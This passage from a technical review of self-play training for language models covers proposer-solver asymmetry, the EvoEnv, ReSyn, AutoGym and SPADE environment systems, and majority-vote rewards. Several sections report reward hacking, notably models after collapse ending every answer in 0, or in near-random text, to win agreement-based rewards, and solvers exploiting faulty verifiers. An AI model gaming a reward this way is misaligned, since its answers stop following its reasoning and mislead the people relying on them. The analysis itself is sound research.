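Their example of extreme asymmetry is a one-way permutation, a function f that maps each string of n bits to a different string of n bits. Computing f is fast, but no fast algorithm can reverse it with more than a negligible chance of success. Cryptographers conjecture that such functions exist. A proposer could choose a random string X, compute Y = f(X) and ask the solver for X, and the verifier would only need to apply f to the solver's answer. For a learner with unlimited computing power, X and Y determine each other,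 so neither is harder to predict. For a learner restricted to fast (polynomial-time) computation,

$$H_{\mathrm{poly}}(X \mid Y) - H_{\mathrm{poly}}(Y \mid X) \ge c \log n$$

where c is a positive constant. The bound follows from the difficulty of guessing. If a learner could assign high probability to the correct X, then drawing a guess from its predictions would often reverse f. A success rate below n^(−c) means that the correct X costs the learner at least c log n bits on average. In the forward direction it simply computes f, and Y costs it almost nothing.

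Liu, Qi and colleagues derive three requirements for lasting improvement. The first is asymmetry between the roles, and a way to pass the solver's progress back to the proposer and verifier so that they keep up. The second is growing capacity, in parameters or reasoning time, because a learner with fixed capacity can absorb only a limited amount of structure. The third is a search for outside information suited to the model's current weaknesses, because a closed loop, or one with a fixed set of documents, eventually runs out of new material.

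Liu, Qi and colleagues' experiments on Absolute Zero's three kinds of task support parts of this argument. Stronger proposers wrote data with a higher estimated S, and the estimate was much higher for writing a program from examples than for predicting inputs or outputs. During repeated self-play, the estimate swung widely instead of rising. The evidence for capacity is weaker, because the estimate rose and then fell as the solver grew. The researchers attribute the fall to memorization by the larger models. The theory guarantees only that a larger budget doesn't increase the total S + H, so S can rise or fall. No experiment added capacity or outside information to a running loop, so both requirements remain untested. Liu, Qi and colleagues also caution that epiplexity is not yet widely validated and that learnable structure may not help with the task of interest.

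### How long the gap lasts

Shi and colleagues describe the gap as durable because the verifier is frozen code that the solver cannot change. The solver can still exploit errors in that code, and the gap can close even when the verifier is perfect.

Giving the solver an interpreter is the quickest way to close the gap between setting a question and answering it. The solver can then write the four-line counting program, which makes the question about as easy to answer as to set. A similar table also finds planted subsets. With 20 numbers and a target of 153, it needs at most about 3,000 updates, which a computer completes almost instantly. Shi and colleagues' solver answers in words, as Absolute Zero's does, so neither experiment shows how much of the gain would be left if the solver could run code. Some gaps should remain, because an interpreter doesn't reveal a hidden document, although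 a search engine might. Some planted problems are also hard for computers.

A solver without an interpreter can still learn to carry out the algorithm. In the example with 3,500 additions, cutting the error rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would raise the chance of a flawless answer from 3% to 70%. The proposer can respond with longer lists, much as RLVE raises its difficulty levels, until the answers no longer fit within the solver's token limit. In one of Shi and colleagues' training runs, that limit was about 16,000 tokens per answer, which 3,500 additions at five tokens each would exceed. Liu, Qi and colleagues distinguish failures caused by running out of tokens from gaps in ability that training could repair. Longer lists also repeat the same procedure, so the solver may become more accurate without learning a new method.

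SPICE measures how fast the gap between proposer and solver closes when the proposer stops training. Liu and colleagues gave questions from the step-200 proposer to later versions of the solver, up to step 640, and the pass rate rose from 55% to 85%. If every question had these pass rates, the share of groups of eight attempts with both passes and failures would fall from 99% to 73%. When they instead gave questions from later proposers to the step-200 solver, its pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. The questions may have become harder, but more of the reference answers may also have been wrong.

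A larger proposer did not make up for a lack of training. The 4B solver reached 43.0% when an untrained 32B model wrote the questions, compared with 44.9% when the 4B model trained as both proposer and solver. The supply of documents is also finite. Training used 128 passages per step for 640 steps, or about 82,000 in total, so each document was drawn four times on average, although the proposer could ask a different question each time.

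When Hu and colleagues trained only the solver role, accuracy on CausalPhys fell to 15.0%. Only 26% of those answers were readable, so much of the drop reflects broken output. On ContPhy, nearly all answers were readable, but accuracy still fell to 17.9%, below the untrained model's 37.1%. The proposer's updates therefore mattered in this system, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of task difficulty.

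The gap can also be too wide from the start. Reversing a one-way permutation on 128-bit strings is a task that is easy to set and check, but all eight attempts will almost certainly fail. The group then gives no learning signal, and the answers look like noise to the solver. A planted subset-sum problem with hundreds of very large numbers can behave similarly. Both tasks meet the first four of Wei's conditions, but he limits his prediction to tasks that are possible to solve. For training, that has to mean tasks the solver already solves occasionally. Liu, Qi and colleagues therefore recommend a ladder of tasks, in which each gap is within the current solver's reach.

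### When the model checks its own answers

An interpreter or a simulator can check answers that the model could not have produced. We have less reason to expect checking to be easier than solving when the model has to judge an answer by reading it. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested how the two abilities affect each other. They trained two versions of each of three Qwen2.5 instruction models on about 17,000 mathematics problems for 1,000 steps. They rewarded one version for solving the problems and the other only for judging whether its own solutions were correct.

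The table gives accuracy in percent. The checking test used solutions written by another model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the solving score is an average over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Checking, before training | Checking, trained to solve | Checking, trained to check | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
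| 3B | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7B | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

Training the models to solve problems barely changed the 1.5B model's checking and made the 3B model's worse. But it improved the 7B model's checking by 4.4 points, nearly as much as the 5.0 points from training on checking itself. The claim that solving doesn't improve checking is therefore supported only by the two smaller models, and Chen, Wang and colleagues did not test models larger than 7B.

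The effect in the other direction is more consistent. Models that practiced only checking solved about as many problems on average as models that practiced solving, and their answers were shorter, averaging 1,152 tokens instead of 4,458 at 7B. They did worse on some benchmarks, however. On the AIME 2025 competition, the 7B model scored 11.7% after checking practice and 18.1% after solving practice. The benchmark table has no scores for untrained models, but a separate test of the 1.5B model includes them. With a majority vote over several answers, checking practice raised that model's MATH500 score from 52.2% to 55.2%, while solving practice raised it to 54.2%. Alternating between the two kinds of practice gave higher average solving scores than solving practice alone at all three model sizes, by 0.9 to 2.5 points.

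Liu, Qi and colleagues require the verifier to keep up with the solver. In these results, sharing weights with the solver was not enough for that at 1.5B and 3B parameters, and the verifier also needed its own training. To train it, Chen, Wang and colleagues had to know which solutions were correct, so they compared each one with a reference answer from the dataset. A model that invents its own problems has no reference answer unless a program, a document or a simulator supplies one.

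## Environments written as code: structure, checks and results

When a program supplies the reference answers, a model can write one program per question or one for a whole family of questions. Absolute Zero's proposer usually writes a short program with a single input, which gives the solver one question. A reusable environment, like those in RLVE, is instead a program that keeps generating new questions.

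An environment makes careful checking practical, because one inspection covers every question the program will produce. The training system can also measure the solver's pass rate on the environment, retire the environment once it becomes too easy, and show it to the proposer as an example. But because an environment is reused, an error in it can mislead the solver many times, rather than once as a wrong answer key for a single question would.

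People wrote RLVE's 400 environments. EvoEnv, which Shi and colleagues introduced in May 2026, leaves most of the writing to the model being trained. It starts from ten seed environments on subjects such as sorting, graphs and number theory. A single model acts as both proposer and solver, without outside questions or answers.

### The parts of an environment

An EvoEnv environment has four parts. A sampler draws an instance of the task from a random seed and a difficulty setting, an oracle computes the reference answer, a renderer turns the instance into a written prompt, and a scorer grades the reply. The subset-counting program from the previous section becomes an environment with a few more lines:

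```python
class CountSubsets:
    def generate(self, seed, level):      # sampler and oracle
        rng = random.Random(seed)
        numbers = [rng.randint(1, 50) for _ in range(8 + 4 * level)]
        target = sum(numbers) // 3
        ways = [1] + [0] * target
        for x in numbers:
            for s in range(target, x - 1, -1):
                ways[s] += ways[s - x]
        return (numbers, target), ways[target]

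    def render(self, instance):           # renderer
        numbers, target = instance
        return f"How many subsets of {numbers} add up to {target}?"

    def score(self, reply, answer):       # scorer
        return float(reply.strip() == str(answer))
```

The `generate` method contains both the sampler and the oracle, as the corresponding method does in EvoEnv. In symbols, a seed σ and a difficulty δ give an instance z and a reference answer a:

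$$(z, a) = G(\sigma, \delta), \qquad x = \Pi(z), \qquad R = S(y, z, a)$$

The solver gets only the prompt x, and its reply y is scored with the reward R. The solver controls only y, so training can't change the answer key.

### Checking the code

At each training step, the proposer writes eight candidates for each of 16 prompts, which contain example environments. Every candidate then goes through up to five layers of validation:

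1. L1 checks that the reply contains valid Python with the expected class and methods.
2. L2 runs all the methods on several seeds and difficulty settings.
3. L3 repeats the generation with the same seeds and compares the instances, prompts and reference answers.
4. L4 checks that prompts and answers change from one seed or difficulty setting to another.
5. L5 tests the scorer. The reference answer must score above zero, while altered, malformed and wrong-type answers must not. The code that reads the reply must also not leak the reference answer.

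These layers can't verify that the oracle computes what the prompt specifies. Suppose the inner loop of the counting program ran upward instead of downward. The program could then use the same number more than once, and for the list 3, 4, 8, 10, 13 and the target 21 it would return 7 instead of 2. It would still pass all five layers, because it runs, gives the same output every time and accepts its own reference answer.

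To catch such errors, the model in training reviews each surviving candidate three times. For each review, it gets the source code, at least one generated instance with its prompt and reference answer, and the results of the scorer tests. It has to follow the data through the program, work through an instance, and check the algorithm and the scorer. If it finds a likely bug in any of the three reviews, the environment stays out of the training pool.

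The verdict doesn't affect the proposer's reward, so the proposer can earn reward for an environment that the reviews reject. If the verdict affected the reward, training would favor code that gets past the reviewer, whether or not the code is correct.

Shi and colleagues tested the reviewer on 79 environments that had passed all five layers, using the verdicts of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, as labels. GPT-5.4 judged 35 of them (44%) faulty, so the mechanical checks alone would have let in many bad environments. A single review by Qwen3-4B-Instruct caught only 12 of the 35. With three reviews and the any-reject rule, the model caught 30 faulty environments, missed 4 and rejected 5 sound ones. (These counts imply 34 faulty environments rather than 35, an inconsistency in the paper.) A majority vote would have caught only 11, so 19 of the 30 were rejected by just one of the three reviews.

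GPT-5.4 judged 4 of the 44 environments that passed the reviews (about 9%) to be faulty. The later pass-rate test removes an environment only if the solver passes every instance or fails every instance. A program with the wrong answer to half of its questions may well survive that test, although Shi and colleagues argue that it will remove faulty environments the reviewer misses.

### Difficulty, novelty and rotation

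To measure an environment's difficulty, the solver answers eight fresh instances, once each. The environment can enter the pool only if the solver passes at least one instance and fails at least one. Any score above zero counts as a pass. Three of the ten seed environments give partial credit, so an environment modeled on them could look solved when most of the answers are only partly right.

The novelty check uses a small, frozen embedding model, which turns text into vectors so that similar texts have similar vectors. For each candidate, the system finds the highest similarity between its prompt template and any earlier one, does the same for its instance-generating code, and averages the two. The candidate can enter the pool only if this average is below 0.80, and its novelty score N is 1 minus the average. An exact copy of earlier code can still get in if its prompt is different enough,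 since a code similarity of 1.0 and a prompt similarity of 0.5 average to 0.75. Shi and colleagues accept some such variants because they give the solver practice with different wording.

The system retires an environment from the active pool after the solver has gone through it five times, and may then use it as an example in later proposal prompts. It keeps an original seed environment if retiring it would reduce the seeds' share of the active pool to below 20%.

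### The proposer's reward

The proposer's reward combines the validation result, the difficulty and the novelty. It can be written as

$$R_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if L1 fails} \\ -0.5 & \text{if only L1 passes} \\ -0.25 + \gamma N & \text{if the candidate stops at L2} \\ \gamma N & \text{if it stops at L3 or L4} \\ Q + \gamma N & \text{if it passes L5} \end{cases}$$

where

$$Q = \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat a - 0.3)^2}{2\sigma_a^2}\right)$$

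Q is highest when the solver passes 30% of the instances. Shi and colleagues set the target below 50% because environments near 50% can quickly become too easy. The weight γ rises from 2 to 5 as the running average of similarity among recent candidates rises from 0.45 to 0.65.

Suppose a candidate passes L5 and the solver gets three of its eight instances right, so â = 0.375. The paper doesn't give a value for σ_a, so this example uses 0.2. Then Q = exp(−0.075² / 0.08), or about 0.93. If the highest prompt and code similarities are 0.70 and 0.60, their average is 0.65 and N = 0.35. With a running average of 0.55, γ is halfway between its limits, at 3.5. The total reward is 0.93 + 3.5 × 0.35, or about 2.16.

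More than half of that reward comes from novelty. A candidate that stops at L4 because its scorer rejects the correct answer earns nothing for Q, but if its average similarity is 0.35, it still earns a novelty bonus of 3.5 × 0.65, or about 2.28. GRPO compares the eight candidates for the same prompt, so it would favor the broken but unusual environment over the working one. Shi and colleagues withhold the novelty bonus from code that fails L2, but with these weights, novelty can still outweigh a failure at any later layer. In the run they examined in detail, the proposer still got better at writing usable environments, and the share of candidates that passed the final stage of validation rose from 42.4% in the first ten steps to 63.0% in the last ten.

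The proposer and solver share parameters and both train with GRPO. The proposer's part of the update has a weight of 0.3, which keeps its long and variable outputs from dominating the solver's training.

### What the EvoEnv experiments found

Shi and colleagues trained three models for 100 steps each. They compared EvoEnv with the self-play system R-Zero, with DAPO on a fixed set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and with RLVE's hand-written environments. The table shows average accuracy (%) across eight mathematics, science and programming benchmarks.

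| Starting model | Untrained | R-Zero | DAPO | RLVE | EvoEnv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 49.2 | 47.8 | 45.8 | 50.3 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.4 | 71.8 | 64.8 | 69.2 | 74.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 71.0 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 69.5 | 73.2 |

EvoEnv was the only method that improved all three models. The result for Qwen3-4B-Thinking is the most striking, because this model was already strong and training on either fixed pool made it worse. Shi and colleagues suggest that the fixed pools had become too easy or no longer suited the model. But ease alone can't explain the fall of 7.6 points with DAPO. Prompts without a training signal barely change the model, so some of the updates must have done harm.

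The paper does not report the number of training runs or how much their results varied. The 16 runs it mentions are repeated evaluations on the five small competition benchmarks. The other three benchmarks had one evaluation run each, and they account for 62% of EvoEnv's 2.4-point gain on Qwen3-4B-Thinking. On one of them, AMC 2023, the score rose from 97.5% to 100%, a difference of one problem out of 40. Repeating the experiment could therefore produce a noticeably larger or smaller gain.

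The training record of Qwen3-4B-Instruct is more direct evidence that the tasks remained useful. The solver's mean score on its training tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.61 as the environments became harder. If every prompt had a pass rate equal to the mean, the share of groups of eight without a signal would have dropped from 36% to 2%. A rise in the share of faulty environments could also have lowered the score, but accuracy on 50 RLVE environments outside the training pool rose from 72.4% to 80.4%, while training on a fixed set of environments left it at about 72%.

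By the end of this 100-step run, EvoEnv had admitted 840 environments. At 128 candidates per step, the proposer would have written about 12,800, so roughly one in fifteen was admitted. The solver trained on 64 prompts per step, or 6,400 in total, which is fewer than eight per environment on average. The run therefore made little use of an environment's ability to keep generating new questions. The environments also had limited variety. Number theory appeared in 68.2% of them, and their names include combinations such as SubsetCycleGCD_PrimeChain.

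Two further experiments with Qwen3-4B-Thinking removed parts of the proposer's reward. Over seven benchmarks, the full method gained 2.4 points, compared with 0.5 without the rewards for validity and difficulty and 0.6 without the novelty bonus. The novelty bonus seems to help despite its large weight, although half of its apparent benefit comes from two benchmarks with one evaluation run each. These experiments changed only the reward, so they don't show how much the admission checks contribute. A controlled experiment in the next section addresses that question.

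### A blind spot in the calibration

An environment's average pass rate can seem suitable even when its prompts give no signal, as with a pool that mixes very easy and very hard tasks. EvoEnv's calibration can't detect this because it draws only one answer per instance.

Suppose that half of an environment's instances are trivial for the solver and the other half are impossible. All eight calibration answers pass with probability 0.5⁸, and all eight fail with the same probability. The chance that the environment meets the difficulty condition is therefore

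$$1 - 2 \times 0.5^8 \approx 99.2\%$$

During training, however, the eight attempts at any one prompt either all pass or all fail, so the environment never produces a learning signal, even though its difficulty looks ideal.

This could easily happen with questions with only two possible answers. In one of the seed environments, the solver has to predict which player will win a number game. If each player wins equally often, a solver that always names the first player is right every time on half of the instances and wrong every time on the other half.

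No check in the paper guards against this. L4 requires prompts and answers to vary between instances, but it doesn't involve the solver. The code reviews look for bugs, and such an environment may have none. Rotation retires an environment after a fixed amount of use, whether or not it has produced a signal. The proposer's reward can't discourage these environments because it uses the same eight answers, and those are distributed just as they would be if every instance had a pass rate of 0.5.

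The solver learns nothing false from such prompts, but each one uses up eight attempts, even if DAPO then discards the group.

The calibration could detect the problem without any extra answers. If the solver answered four instances twice each, the system could admit the environment only when at least one pair of answers had different results. The half-trivial environment would always fail this test. An environment with a pass rate of 0.5 on every instance would pass it with probability 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. At EvoEnv's target of 0.3, the probability would be 89%, compared with 94% under the current rule. The new rule would reject slightly more good environments, but it would also remove those from which the solver can't learn anything.

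### Writing the task first: ReSyn

EvoEnv's proposer writes a complete environment before the system checks it for faults. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) follows the same order but uses a separate, stronger model as the proposer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 wrote eight environments for each of about 100 keywords, such as "graph coloring" and "time scheduling". Each environment pairs generated questions with a verifier written in code.

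Claude also reviewed the environments. Each one needed either a verifier that works without a reference answer or a task that is much easier with a computer than by hand. Claude then looked for ambiguous questions and loopholes, and had one chance to revise any environment that failed. Finally, Claude's solve rate had to fall significantly as the difficulty level rose from 1 to 5. This left 418 environments.

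This difficulty test has a weakness similar to EvoEnv's. If Claude solved every question at levels 1 and 2 and none at levels 3 to 5, its solve rate would fall significantly with difficulty (p ≈ 0.03 for the five averages), even though no level would give mixed results. The test also measures difficulty for Claude rather than for the solver. ReSyn is less affected by the problem because it trains the solver with DAPO.

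He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for 400 steps on 16,000 questions from these environments. Its accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 23 reasoning tasks, and from 11.2% to 14.3% on a harder successor. The gain on the successor is less impressive because always giving the most common answer to each task would score 13.1%. The BIG-Bench Hard result also needs some caution, since some of the keywords came from showing Claude one problem from each of that benchmark's tasks. But accuracy also rose from 82.3% to 91.4% on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark that didn't supply keywords.

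The solver scored 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard with verifiers written in code, 74.9% when code computed a reference answer instead, and 68.8% when Claude worked out the answers in words. This suggests that running code mattered much more than whether the code checked an answer or computed one. Checking and computing can also be hard to tell apart. In the paper's example, which asks for the lowest-cost path through a grid, the verifier finds the lowest cost itself and compares it with the solver's answer.

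He and colleagues also varied the number of environments while keeping the total number of questions at about 16,000. The solver scored 75.2% with 400 environments, 69.9% with 100 and 71.2% with 25. The higher score with 400 fits RLVE's finding that variety helps, but the lower score with 100 than with 25 suggests that the choice of environments or random variation between runs also matters.

### Fixing the solution first: AutoGym and Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play

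A proposer can also plan the solution to a task before it builds the environment. *AutoGym* (Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin, 2026) starts from a blueprint that lists the steps to the answer, the data they require and the criteria for success. In one example, a purchasing manager asks whether his metals suppliers in the Asia-Pacific region are "hitting the mark this quarter". The steps are to select the right deliveries from a log, calculate the share that arrived on time and compare it with a threshold in a table of company policies.

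AutoGym then builds the tables. The log has 800 rows, of which 96 are relevant, and the system adds distractors such as an 85% threshold that applies to a different measure. It computes the reference answer by running the blueprint's steps on the finished tables. Of the 96 deliveries, 78 were on time, or 81.25%, which is below the correct threshold of 90%. Because the answer is computed from the finished tables, it can still be correct when the data differ from the original plan.

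The generator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote office tasks at two difficulty settings. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged below 0.30 on 39% of the tasks in the harder setting, compared with 21.5% of tasks that human experts wrote for the same tools. But its average score was between 0.30 and 0.80 on only 10% of the harder tasks, compared with 34.7% of the easier ones, so the easier setting would probably be more useful for training this model.

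Planning the solution first did not prevent mistakes. Before repair, about 200 of the 350 tasks in the harder setting (57%) looked hard. Three rounds of repair fixed some tasks and removed 70 that remained inconsistent or impossible to verify. Afterward, 109 tasks were hard, and the number of easy tasks had risen from 105 to 143. At least 38 tasks had therefore become easy, so errors had accounted for much of their difficulty. A reward for low pass rates would have favored these tasks before repair.

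There is little evidence yet on how well AutoGym's tasks work for training. Noronha and colleagues trained an 8B model for 500 steps on 600 instruction-following tasks. They report that the training reward rose but give no results on other tasks.

Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, take the solution out of the language model's hands. Their pipeline starts with a standard type of planning problem, such as managing stock or routing deliveries, and draws its parameters at random. An ordinary algorithm then computes the best possible result, u*, and the result of a simple default strategy, u₀. Only after that does a language model turn the problem into a business scenario with a database, instructions and at least ten tools. An agent that achieves the result u earns

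$$r = \frac{u - u_0}{u^* - u_0}$$

with values below 0 raised to 0 and values above 1 lowered to 1.

In one environment, the agent runs a warehouse that sells three components over six days. It decides how much of each to order, but sees only unreliable forecasts unless it uses a tool to look up the true demand. The default strategy makes a profit of 22.74 and the best possible plan makes 45.01, so a profit of 40 earns a reward of (40 − 22.74) / 22.27, or about 0.78. The best plan assumes full knowledge of demand, so an agent that has to pay for information may not be able to reach a reward of 1.

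For most problem types, the pipeline checks the generated code by playing the known best strategy through it and comparing the result with u*. In a separate test of 80 environments, Shen and colleagues ran three strategies twice each. None of the 480 runs crashed or beat the stored optimum, and repeating a run always gave the same result.

The pipeline produced 3,300 environments for a few cents each. Training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 2,176 of them, from three types of problem, raised its mean score on five types from 0.204 to 0.815. The untrained model scored 0.962 when given the same problems written out in full and access to Python, so it could already solve them, and training mainly improved how it gathered information and planned over many steps. The improvement carried over to a simulated online business, where the average final balance rose from 54,294 to 182,844, with five runs before training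 and five after. The gain on a set of tool-use tests was smaller, from 61.25 to 64.08.

This approach gives strong answer keys because the language model doesn't write them, but people have to supply a solution method for each type of problem. The model can vary the setting and the interface, but it doesn't invent new kinds of task. EvoEnv allows new kinds of task, but its answer keys are only as reliable as the model's code and the checks on it.

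### Training the proposer as well: SPADE

ReSyn, AutoGym and Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play do not train the model that writes the environments. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains one model as both proposer and solver, as EvoEnv does, but in environments that can last many turns. In the main experiments, the proposer writes batches of 24 games as Python programs. Its prompts draw on a collection of 15,000 mathematics and science documents and on earlier games that earned it a high reward.

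The proposer also writes a hint for each game. The solver plays 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it, and the game's regret is the difference between the two average scores. In one game, the average rose from 0.30 to 0.65 with the hint, a regret of 0.35. A game has zero regret if it is impossible or if the solver always wins it. Impossible mazes also have zero regret in Dennis and colleagues' method, which uses a second agent instead of the same model with a hint.

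Regret makes up 40% of the proposer's reward. The other 60% depends on the solver's win rate without the hint and is highest when that rate is between 40% and 60%. The proposer is updated only after the solver has trained on a set of games for several steps, so that the win rate covers the whole period.

The table gives average scores in percent over eight benchmarks. The "fixed games" baseline uses games that the same model wrote before training.

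| Starting model | Untrained | Fixed games | RLVE | SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

SPADE outscored RLVE by 1.6 points at 4B, 1.7 at 8B and 5.3 at 30B. Four sets of computer-generated puzzles account for 82% of the 30B model's gain over its starting point, while its scores on two mathematics competitions rose by only 1.3 and 0.9 points. In a separate experiment with simulated tools instead of games, the 30B model's score on ACEBench-Agent, which tests multi-step tasks, rose from 62.0 to 75.9.

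These results also complicate EvoEnv's finding that hand-written environments harm strong reasoning models. Liu, Yu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, and RLVE improved its scores on all eight benchmarks, raising AIME 2025 from 67.1 to 69.6. In Shi and colleagues' experiment, RLVE lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's AIME 2025 score from 78.8 to 75.0. The models and training lengths differ, so neither result shows how hand-written environments affect reasoning models in general.

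Training the proposer helped keep the games at a useful difficulty. The share of games that the 30B solver won between 20% and 80% of the time rose to about a third during training, but the rest were still too easy or too hard.

A high regret doesn't guarantee that a game is correct, either. The stated checks for games cover syntax and execution, and the proposer writes each hint after writing the game's code. The faulty counting program from earlier, for example, uses numbers more than once, so it will usually mark a solver wrong for following the question as written. A hint that numbers may repeat would let the solver match the faulty answer key, and the proposer would earn a high regret for its own mistake.

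## Where correct answers come from and which tasks are admitted

A system that trains on tasks it writes itself needs a filter for admitting tasks and a source of correct answers to determine which attempts earn reward. EvoEnv and SPADE handle most of both by running code. Other systems get their answers from a formal proof, a majority vote or a judging model.

| Source | Where it works | What a rewarded answer has done | What can still be wrong |
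|---|---|---|---|
| Execution | Questions that a program can answer | Matched the program's output | The program may not compute what the question asks |
| Formal proof | Programs and theorems with a formal statement | Satisfied the statement in every case | The statement may demand too little |
| Majority vote | Questions with short answers that are easy to compare | Matched the solver's most common answer | The most common answer may be wrong |
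| Judging model | Any text | Convinced the judge | The judge may accept a convincing mistake |

Executing code or checking a proof gives a grounded reward, which depends on something outside the model. A majority vote gives a self-consistency reward, which scores an attempt by whether it agrees with the model's other answers to the same question.

### Why a majority vote rewards any agreement

In the simplest version, the solver's most common final answer becomes the label, and every attempt that matches it gets a reward of 1. In a variant, each attempt's reward is the fraction of the group that gave the same answer, so if 10 of 16 attempts share an answer, each of those 10 gets 10/16.

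Let q_a be the probability that the solver gives the answer a. Under the variant, an attempt with that answer earns about q_a in a large group, and such attempts occur with probability q_a. The average reward is therefore

$$E[\text{reward}] \approx \sum_a q_a^2$$

Under the yes/no rule, the average is the largest q_a. Both averages reach their maximum of 1 when one answer has all the probability. Neither formula depends on which answer is correct, so agreement on a wrong answer gets the same reward as agreement on the right one.

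In the earlier example, the solver must count the subsets of 3, 4, 8, 10 and 13 that add up to 21. The correct answer is 2. If 10 of 16 attempts overlook a subset and answer 1, while the other 6 answer 2, GRPO gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.77 and each correct answer −1.29, so the update makes the mistake more common. Once all 16 attempts agree, only the drift penalty can move the solver away from the shared answer.

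A solver can reach full agreement by learning to solve each question reliably. It can also get the maximum reward on every question by learning to end every reply with the same answer.

### Training runs that ended in one answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the yes/no vote on three sets of human-written mathematics problems. Each training step used 16 questions, with 32 attempts per question. They tested the model on three other sets of competition problems and compared it with a model trained on the true answers.

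On all three training sets, the self-trained model's peak score was about twice the starting model's. On two of them, it matched a model trained with true answers. On the third, DAPO's collection of 17,398 problems, its test accuracy at first rose just as fast as with true answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply. That peak was about 75% of the final score of the model trained with true answers.

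The fall coincided with a jump in the training reward and in the model's distance from its starting point. After the collapse, the model produced nearly random tokens followed by a final answer that hardly depended on the question. Repeated questions can't explain this, because at 16 questions per step the model was still on its first pass through the collection when its performance peaked. On the MATH training set, the same collapse appeared only after more than two passes. Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training at the peak, but finding the peak requires a small set of problems with known answers.

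Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, saw a similar collapse in science. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on physics, chemistry and biology questions, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote over 16 attempts. Accuracy rose at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. They report that the model came to give 0 as its final answer regardless of the question. In one reply from step 846, the reasoning correctly calculates that 68.4 g of sucrose must be dissolved in 100 g of water to reach a given concentration. In another, it contains the correct formula for the top speed of a wheel under friction. Both replies still end in 0 and earn the full reward, because all the other attempts at each question also end in 0. The model could evidently still do the science, but the reward had led it to give final answers that didn't follow from its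 reasoning.

Of the models tested, only the mathematics-trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved with majority voting. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its training reward rose. But when Rahman and colleagues first trained the Llama base model on 43,500 worked solutions with explicit reasoning, majority voting improved its test scores. The improvement was larger when they also trained it beforehand on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. Their standard run lasted 496 steps, so these results don't rule out a later collapse like the one at 3B.

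Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, had already warned that a model could exploit a majority-vote reward by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. Their alternative also rewards consistent reasoning. After each step of an attempt, it compares how probable the model finds that attempt's final answer with how probable it finds the answers from other attempts. An attempt gets a higher reward if its reasoning favours its own answer early and continues to do so. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct reached 51.2% on MATH-500 with this reward, against 51.8% for GRPO with true answers. But if every attempt answered 0, there would be no other answers to compare, so each step would count as fully consistent and every attempt would get the highest consistency score.

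### Why harder questions make worse labels

In these experiments, people wrote the questions. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) combines voting with questions the model writes itself. It starts with two copies of one model and trains them separately, one as a "Challenger" that writes questions and the other as a solver that answers them. The Challenger is rewarded for questions near the limit of the solver's ability, and the solver's majority vote supplies the labels. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 6.49 points on mathematics benchmarks and 7.54 on general reasoning. *SPICE* and *EvoEnv* report smaller gains from the method in their own comparisons.

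Labels chosen by a vote among a solver's attempts tend to become less reliable as questions get harder. How fast this happens depends on how often the wrong answers agree. The correct answer can win with only two votes if the wrong answers all differ, but it needs more than half the votes if they are all the same. A solver that is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer gets the correct label from 15 attempts only 21% of the time.

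When Qwen3-4B-Base, the model that R-Zero improved, attempted each MATH-500 problem 64 times, its majority answer was correct on about 75% of the problems (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026, *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*). On the 134 problems at the highest difficulty level, the majority answer was correct on 68, or 51%.

R-Zero's Challenger earns the most reward for questions on which 50% of the solver's answers agree. The shared answer may be correct or a repeated mistake, and the reward is the same either way. Training on this reward therefore pushes the Challenger toward questions whose labels are less trustworthy.

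### When wrong votes cancel out

Wilson and colleagues argue that even a large share of wrong labels may do little harm. A training update sums contributions from many questions and applies the total to shared parameters. They estimate that with batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. A wrong label therefore matters mainly if it pushes the model in the same direction as other wrong labels.

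To make this precise, let G_true be the update with correct labels and G_vote the update with vote labels. Wilson and colleagues write

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

where β measures how much the wrong labels shorten the step and E⊥ is a sideways push at right angles to the correct direction. The size of that push relative to the correct update, R, satisfies

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

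Here ε is the share of wrong labels, B is the number of questions in the batch, and s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of one question's error and correct contribution. The average cosine between two questions' errors is ρ_e, and the average cosine between their correct contributions is ρ_g. These measure how closely the errors, or the correct contributions, align.

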